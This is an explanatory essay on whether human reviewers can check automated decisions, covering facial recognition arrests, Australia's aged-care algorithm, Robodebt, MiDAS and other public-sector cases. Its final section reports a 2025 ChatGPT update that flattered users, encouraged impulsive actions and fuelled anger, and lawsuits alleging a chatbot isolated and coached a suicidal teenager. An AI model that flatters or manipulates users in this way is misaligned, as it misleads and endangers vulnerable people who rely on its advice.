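Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union explain in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* how a facial recognition match can spoil a witness's identification. Police place the matched person's photograph in a line-up beside people who look less like the suspect, and the witness picks the closest face. The witness is responding to the same resemblance as the software, so the choice does not independently confirm the match. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures after learning that the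 software had matched them.

A single facial recognition match can come to look like several pieces of evidence, as it did in the case of Kimberlee Williams. Someone impersonated bank customers in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list, where a member ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition software, but told police in the other two only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation.

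Detectives in all three counties thought the photographs looked alike, and none checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, where she had never been. She spent six months in jail in 2021 before prosecutors dropped the last charges. This account comes from the ACLU, which represents her, so it gives one side of the dispute.

Two neighbouring police forces responded differently to another match. After a series of bank thefts in North Dakota, Clearview AI's software matched a picture to Angela Lipps, a woman in Tennessee. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that, according to her lawsuit, West Fargo police declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match. Fargo police obtained a warrant. Lipps was in custody from July until prosecutors dismissed the charges on 24 December 2025, and the city has since acknowledged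 errors in the investigation.

If the lawsuit is right, the difference was what each force did with the match. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that, according to the complaint, West Fargo and the state had policies against relying on facial recognition alone. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, proposes testing whether a check is independent by setting aside the software's suggestion and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence. By the ACLU's account, no such evidence would have remained in the Williams case.

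Officers also overestimate the software. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Some British officers don't know the rules either. In a 2026 survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, about a third wrongly thought that a match meets the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The respondents were only 13% of eligible users, so the share among all users could be quite different. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, also reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match.

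A police department can require a second check that does not reliably happen. New York's requires a peer review and a supervisor's approval before a possible facial recognition match goes to an investigator. But its Intelligence Division marked about 33% of the searches it recorded in 2024 and 2025 as having had no supervisory review, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The city's watchdog found the written requirement ambiguous, so some officers may have thought they were following it.

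#### How often does this happen?

The highest recent count of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States is at least 16, from Clare Garvie of the Policing Project. She gave the figure to Fox News, and Attack of the Fanboy relayed her remarks in September 2026. Yu and Wessler named 14 people in April. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a count of at least nine as of March 2026. These are minimum figures because they include only cases that became public, and compilers may miss some of those. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes two arrests in Florida investigations that are not on the ACLU's list.

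Other cases may never come to light. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, some people did not know that facial recognition had played a part in their arrest, so they would have had no reason to contact a lawyer about the software. A person who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail may also go uncounted.

To turn any of these counts into an error rate, we would need to know how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were wrong, but the available figures are mostly for searches. New York's Facial Identification Section carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, and Miami police ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024. Many searches produce no arrest, so dividing 16 by the number of searches would understate the danger to someone the police have already matched.

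In a trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia, police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of which were incorrect. Those errors were 0.0009% of the faces scanned but almost 4% of the alerts, and an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure. The American cases show that a check that isn't independent of the system can put an innocent person in jail, but we can't estimate from them how often it does.

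### Loss of skill

Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. *The oversight paradox* applies the same reasoning to professionals who use AI. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may become less able to notice what a draft has left out. The piece has no new data on whether this happens.

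Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In late 2021, four centres in Poland began using AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. The doctors used it for only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

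That share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other explanations remain because the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. In the later period, doctors who had AI help found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%. If the tool helps at all, this fall suggests that something else had changed, although this smaller gap could be due to chance.

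Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have picked up a habit rather than lost a skill in Bainbridge's sense. After weeks of having software point at suspicious spots, they may have searched less actively when it was off, and that habit might be quicker to reverse. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the study doesn't show what happens to trainees who learn with AI from the beginning.

The benefits office could face that problem within a few years. A caseworker hired after the office starts using the model may see only flagged claims. Unless someone shows her ordinary files, she could come to believe that overpayments are far more common than they are. She would also have little practice in recognising claims that are unusual but correct, which is the skill she needs to reject a wrong flag.

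### Laws that rely on the reviewer

Governments have often considered an algorithm acceptable if a person checks it. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and documents on risk scores used in American criminal courts and child welfare.

| What the policy calls for | Documents |
|---|---:|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 |
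| Human discretion over the decision | 14 |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 |

Green's first finding is that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the checking that these policies require. Limits on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to evade, since an agency can add a person who approves everything. The policies that require "meaningful" input try to close this loophole, but none of them defines the term. They suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

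A high override rate does not prove that oversight is good. Judges in several American jurisdictions override risk scores, frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and often more harshly when the defendant is Black. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

His second finding is that the policies can do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. They also shift blame to the people using it. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the system, and that the chief had put its error rate at 96%. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it, instead of relying on someone to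 check its output afterward.

The policy documents show what lawmakers expect of reviewers, while the claim that reviewers fail rests on Green's reading of other people's experiments and field studies. Those studies include an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Reviewers can sometimes do the job, so an office can't tell from the general finding whether its own reviewers will fail.

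### When people and AI do better together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A positive value here means the combination did better.

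| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---:|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People with AI usually did better than people without it, but the combination tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether that was the person or the AI. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

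A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the advice is wrong. People who were weaker than the AI improved by following it, but lost some of that gain when they wrongly overruled it. This fits Bainbridge's worry about asking operators to judge a computer that a company installed because it outperformed them. Combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions, such as choosing between set options, and seemed to do better when creating something, though far fewer experiments tested that.

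Gaube and colleagues use the term synergy for a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone, and they treat it as the most ambitious of three aims for oversight. The others are taking over when the system fails and detecting its errors. Reviewers might fall short of synergy and still prevent some serious harm. They might also reach synergy on average scores while still missing a rare error that ruins someone's finances.

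The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023. AI has improved since then, so it probably now does better than people alone on more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a human reviewer to those tasks would more often lower average accuracy than raise it.

That may not be true of the benefits office. In the experiments on hotel reviews and birds, the person and the software judged the same text or picture, but a caseworker can phone a claimant and learn that what looks like two jobs is one job whose employer changed its name. The model had no access to that information, and the caseworker can get it only if she has more than five minutes for the file.

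## What happened when public bodies automated decisions without an effective check?

A caseworker who phones a claimant and discovers a mistake can help only if she has the authority to correct it. Several public bodies have automated decisions about benefits and care in ways that took this authority from their staff or made nobody responsible for using it. Most of their systems used fixed rules rather than machine learning.

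### Australia's home-care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much public money an older Australian receives for help at home. An assessor visits or telephones the person, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers into a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), one algorithm then sets the funding level and another sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits.

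There are eight funding levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

The national audit office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, insists artificial intelligence does not decide anyone's care. The funding rules have three layers, which consider in turn what a person can do, how well existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. The third layer uses regression equations, formulas whose weights come from a statistical analysis of past cases. In an October 2025 email, which the Department of Health, Disability and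 Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, an official noted that the published rules did not specify these equations.

#### How assessors lost the override

In early guidance, the department told assessors that they could override the algorithm, according to HelloCare (2026). But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that witnesses told a Senate inquiry the decision to remove this power dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, more than a year before the launch.

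The department did not spell out the restriction to assessors until 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began, when it issued a revised manual and prepared talking points for calls to assessment organisations. Assessors recommending ongoing home support had to accept whatever level the algorithm produced. The override button stayed in the software for a few other purposes, such as end-of-life care and residential care. The department planned to monitor its use and follow up with organisations whose staff used it for anything else.

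The department also prepared a reply to the question of how it would know the algorithm was right once assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. It planned to say that the algorithm rested on data from more than 22,000 assessments, and that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the form. This is the control gap, because an assessor who was sure that someone at level 3 needed level 4 could only check the answers already entered. If the invented benefits office had the same rule, all 1,800 wrong flags would stand, however carefully its caseworkers read the files.

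The government defends the rule by arguing that people with the same needs should get the same money. Rae has said that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. The argument has some merit, because discretion can also be unfair, as Green's evidence on American judges and risk scores shows. But an algorithm can be consistently wrong. If it undervalues a certain illness, it will do so for everyone who has it, and no assessor can make an exception.

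#### What the department had tested

The 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data for the department, and its report is among the released documents. The consultants judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside people's funding decisions. They did not review the modelling, and they said it was outside their scope to examine whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding.

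The department's most senior official later confirmed that nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before the launch, HelloCare reports. No independent professional had audited its results either, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. In a stronger test, the Hindustan Times article explains, researchers would assess many people, record the care they then received, and find out whether that care produced good results. The designers of the Australian tool instead had experts estimate from the assessment answers how much support a person would need, which experts can disagree about.

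Requests for review offer some evidence of how the tool performed. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It changed 132 decisions and confirmed 92. People withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. (These categories leave 65 requests unexplained.)

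Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 132 (59%). This share doesn't measure the algorithm's error rate, because people with a bad result are more likely to ask for a review, and some of the changes may have corrected an assessor's answers rather than the algorithm. Many people who received too little may also never have asked for one. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request for review.

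#### Who was harmed, and who could act

Some of the most serious complaints are about waiting times rather than money. SBS describes a man of almost 92 who received the second-highest funding level, about A$58,000 a year, which was more than his family expected. But the algorithm gave him a low priority, and his family learned he would wait ten months. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a similar complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a ten-to-eleven-month wait.

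More than 6,400 people died while waiting for their funding, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Over 106,000 people were still waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026. The priority algorithm affects who waits longest, but the length of the queue depends mainly on how much care the government funds and providers can supply, so it would be wrong to blame the algorithm for all of these deaths.

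Assessors could not correct a wrong priority, but the government could change the rules. On 3 June 2026, when the system had been running for seven months, the government announced faster access for people with motor neurone disease. The tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently they needed help. Rae also said he was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities, though in March he had said it was "doing a good job".

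#### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal administration, opened an inquiry in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The trials and consultations the department cited in its defence concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check that every assessor held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

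In October 2025 the department had told assessment organisations that its restriction followed "clear legal guidance". Anderson concluded that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*.

The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's algorithm produced clinically correct results or establish how many people received a wrong one. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) had warned in April that an inquiry focused on complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself. The Ombudsman's report is therefore strong evidence of poor administration and a missing safeguard, but it doesn't show how accurate the tool is.

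Anderson recommended changing the law so that the officials who approve assessments could substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. According to Liao, that procedure lets assessors revise the answers they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding level. If Liao is right, the concession is smaller than Brown suggests in reporting that people will be able to overrule the tool.

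The government expects to open a further review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after the launch. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

In November 2026, a Senate committee made 19 recommendations in an interim report and called for an immediate change in the law to let people override the algorithms. According to HeadTopics, Rae replied that Labor had doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion and that providers had been slow to meet demand. His reply may help explain the queue, but it does not address the recommendation on overrides. Opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change the algorithm's output and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to be reassessed.

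### Robodebt

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme. The first called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The second called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Officials had discussed the first recommendation by email thirteen days before the home-care launch, and one argued that experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But the department did not publish information about the algorithm until 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was still unclear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

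Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and used fixed rules to look for past overpayments of welfare benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, the person had to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If they did not explain it, the system could divide their annual income equally across the fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

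Suppose a claimant at the invented benefits office earns 2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits and owes nothing. Her annual income is 26,000, so averaging gives 1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she earned nothing. If the office reduces benefits by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100 a fortnight, it would wrongly calculate that it had overpaid her by 450 a fortnight, or 5,850 in total.

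The computer did the arithmetic correctly, but the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. According to the Royal Commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. From 2017, tribunal members also rejected debts calculated this way, but the department neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so a person who won cleared only their own debt, while others continued to receive letters. The Commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office when it investigated the scheme in 2017.

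Ministers and senior officials could have ended the scheme at any time, but they failed to act on a known problem until November 2019, when they abandoned debts based only on averaging. That was nearly five years after the legal advice and shortly before the government conceded a Federal Court test case that a former student had brought with the help of Victoria Legal Aid.

When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunds, the settlement provided A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, after new evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case. The Commission also heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts.

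### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefits by their estimated risk of error or fraud. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) added that the officials who reviewed a high-risk application were not told why the model had scored it so highly.

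The tax authority's actions after the check did the most financial damage. Parents paid part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, or had made another paperwork mistake, the authority could demand back the whole year's benefit. A family that received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of its own contribution might have to repay the entire €10,000, even though it had spent the money on childcare. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents whom it considered seriously at fault. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt.

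The model did not select some of these families, who would have been treated the same way without any software. In the authority's group investigations, officials who suspected one childminding agency stopped payments to hundreds of its customers.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised one of the authority's group investigations, and an internal legal adviser wrote that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice. Courts could have softened the repayment rule, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the strict reading until October 2019. Persistent parents, their lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

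The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, and many were still waiting for a full settlement. Officials had to examine each case individually to work out what the family had lost, and they had failed to give cases that attention at the start.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The system applied fixed rules to compare claims with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period and treat the result as evidence that someone had worked while claiming benefits. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system could find them guilty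 of fraud without anyone on staff looking at the case.

Michigan law allowed a fraud penalty of four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Some claimants learned of the accusation only when their money was taken, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and reported separate results for cases the system had decided alone and cases a person had also handled.

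| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings had produced the more widely quoted error rate of 93%.

The table shows that a person had taken part in nearly 10,000 wrong findings, so adding staff was not a sufficient safeguard. The rate was lower for cases with human involvement, but this doesn't establish that people prevented about half of the errors, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and staff may have handled cases with stronger evidence. "Some human involvement" could also include cases in which staff did very little.

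The agency could have switched off the automatic findings at any time, but it didn't do so until 2015, after almost two years, while claimants were challenging the system in court. The state refunded about $21 million. It then argued for years that the claimants could not sue it for further damages, until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after the system began.

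### South Africa's relief grant

Automated checks can also harm people by refusing them before they receive anything. In 2020, South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, which has paid adults with little or no income between R350 and R370 a month (about $20). People could apply only online, and the social security agency used fixed rules to compare their details with government databases and bank records. Under later rules, receiving more than R624 in their account in a month could disqualify them.

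Money entering an account is a poor proxy for income when people borrow from relatives or hold money for someone else. A woman whose sister sends her R700 for a child's school uniform has no more to live on than before, but she may fail the bank check because she appears too well off. She knows what the money was for, but the rules did not let her submit new evidence on appeal, so whoever decided the appeal had little reason to reach a different answer.

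The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the online-only application, the broad definition of income, the reliance on bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence were unlawful. It also ordered the government to plan increases to the grant and the income threshold. The government appealed, and judges heard the appeal on 25 August 2026.

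By the time of the ruling, the grant had existed for more than four years. A refused applicant who needed R370 for food that month could not wait for the courts. Correcting the errors is also harder than in Michigan, because the South African government has no record of money taken that it could return. Someone would have to work out which of the millions of refusals were wrong, using evidence that applicants had no chance to provide when they were refused.

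### A false gun alert at a school

One evening in October 2025, an AI system flagged an image of a student holding a crisp packet after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system used Omnilert software to look for guns in the school's camera images. The school system's safety team examined the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert, but armed police still responded.

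The principal did not realise that the team had cancelled the alert. She contacted the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the teenager and searched him before they found the empty packet. Nobody fired, but a frightened movement could have led them to shoot.

The review took only minutes and reached the right answer, so better training for the reviewers would not have helped. The cancellation had to reach everyone who had seen the alert, and one of them acted without it. Omnilert and the school superintendent said the system had worked as intended because it had raised an alert for people to check. The software did perform that narrow task, but the check was meant to keep police from confronting an unarmed student, and the arrangement failed to do that. The county's school system apologised and offered counselling, and local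 politicians called for a review of how it used the technology.

### How much of the damage came from the software?

One way to divide responsibility is to imagine changing the software while everything else stays the same, and then the reverse.

Robodebt's unlawful debts came from the policy of averaging income, which the computer carried out correctly, so a more reliable computer would not have prevented them. A clerk with a calculator would have produced the same kind of debts, but automation produced many more. Before the scheme, officials investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year. At its height, the system sent out about that many letters a week.

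The Dutch tax authority's use of a model that treated nationality as a sign of risk was a separate wrong. With a fair model, the authority would have burdened a different mix of families, but each would still have risked losing a year's benefit over a small mistake. Far fewer people would have been ruined if parliament or the courts had made repayments proportionate, though the selection would still have been discriminatory. Most of the financial loss therefore seems to come from the law and from how officials and judges applied it.

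Of the benefits cases, MiDAS is the one in which the software was most at fault. Its rules turned missing replies and averaged earnings into findings of fraud, and most of those findings were wrong. But the agency chose to let the findings take effect without a check, and the fourfold penalty was law before MiDAS existed. In Baltimore County, the software made the initial mistake, which poor communication then made dangerous. South Africa's bank check applied a definition of income that officials had written into the regulations.

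Nobody can yet make this division for the Australian home-care tool. If the independent review finds that the algorithm's levels are mostly right, the main fault will be the lack of an exception for unusual cases. If it finds that the algorithm regularly underestimates certain needs, an override would help only people whose assessors noticed the error, and the formula would need to change.

All of these cases became known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often automated public decisions fail. To estimate that, researchers would need to list such systems, including those that never made the news, and check their results. Some would turn out to work well, and others might be causing unnoticed harm. The ignored warnings may also have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight, because officials who run successful programmes receive complaints too. That excuse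 is weakest for Robodebt, where the warning was written legal advice that the method did not comply with the law.

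## Can users supervise the chatbots, cars and agents they rely on?

The public bodies in those cases had staff, records and courts that could eventually expose a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home, or lets a car steer itself along a motorway, has none of these. Companies that sell these products usually make the user the last check. They put a notice under the chat window that answers may be wrong, require drivers in the car's manual to keep watching, and have agents request permission before paying for something. How much protection this gives depends on what the user can see and do.

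| Product | What the user can see | What the user can do | What the user usually can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Its replies | Ignore or rate a reply, end the chat | Whether an update has changed the replies |
| Car with driver assistance | The road and the dashboard | Steer or brake at any moment | When the system is about to miss something |
| Driverless taxi | The road, from a passenger seat | Ask the car to stop, call the company | What the car has failed to detect |
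| AI agent | Progress reports and requests for approval | Approve, refuse or stop | Which early assumption a step depends on |

### The chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed most of the company's checks. After a model's initial training, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its responses with reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

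The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so users' feedback probably helped cause the flattery, even though the thumbs buttons are among the few ways users can correct a chatbot.

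Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. But no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some expert testers also said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

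OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, encouraging impulsive actions and fuelling anger. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

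OpenAI could withdraw the update within five days because it could see the pattern and change the model. The 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, could do neither. The company had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. A woman who described a quarrel with her sister that weekend and received warm support for cutting off contact had no reason to suspect the software, and may have concluded that she was right.

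OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. In its account, OpenAI didn't report how many people acted on the replies they received that weekend.

### What signs of distress can and can't show

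Six months later, the company estimated how many conversations contain signs of serious distress, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

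The user figure for suicide includes only explicit indications, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. OpenAI had announced that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These estimates depend on software that detects rare events, and OpenAI warns that some detections are wrong. The problem is the same as with the benefits office's wrong flags, but more extreme. If one user in 10,000 has a condition, a detector that is right 99% of the time would flag about 100 healthy people for each one who is ill. The software could also miss people who hide their distress or describe it in unusual terms.

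Even a correct detection does not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. A person may have been ill for months and turned to the chatbot because nobody else was available. The conversation may also have started the crisis or made an existing one worse. The same message could trigger the detector in each case. Suicidal thoughts are also common among people who never use a chatbot. In a 2023 US government survey, about 5% of adults reported having seriously considered suicide in the past year.

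To separate cause from coincidence, researchers have to compare similar people who use different products, or none. OpenAI's A/B tests make this kind of comparison, but the measures it lists for them are ratings, preferences and usage, not users' state of mind. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

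A chatbot can also respond badly to distress that it did not cause. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80% across these three areas. Clinicians helped to develop those standards, but when clinicians rated replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate is based on the text of the replies and doesn't measure whether fewer users came to harm.

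### The lawsuits over deaths

Families have sued in American courts, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in spring 2025, filed the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

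OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of the product (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*, 2026, quoting NBC News). This defence puts much of the burden of safe use on a 16-year-old in crisis.

In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers Raine's case and others from across the state. Five of the eight cases in the original request concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit from the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg,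 who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately, as Florida had done in June. They allege that the company told parents its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also lists four private suits from the same day. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father was among those still suing OpenAI in the San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

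A central legal question is whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because the strict rules on defective products traditionally don't apply to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, National Law Review reports. The closest precedent is a Florida wrongful-death suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left the question open, while National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product. The May 2025 order supports the second reading, but only for claims about the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations. The parties settled before a trial, so nobody had to prove that the design caused the death.

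The transcripts can establish what ChatGPT wrote, but the families still have to prove that its design was defective and that a safer design would probably have changed what happened.

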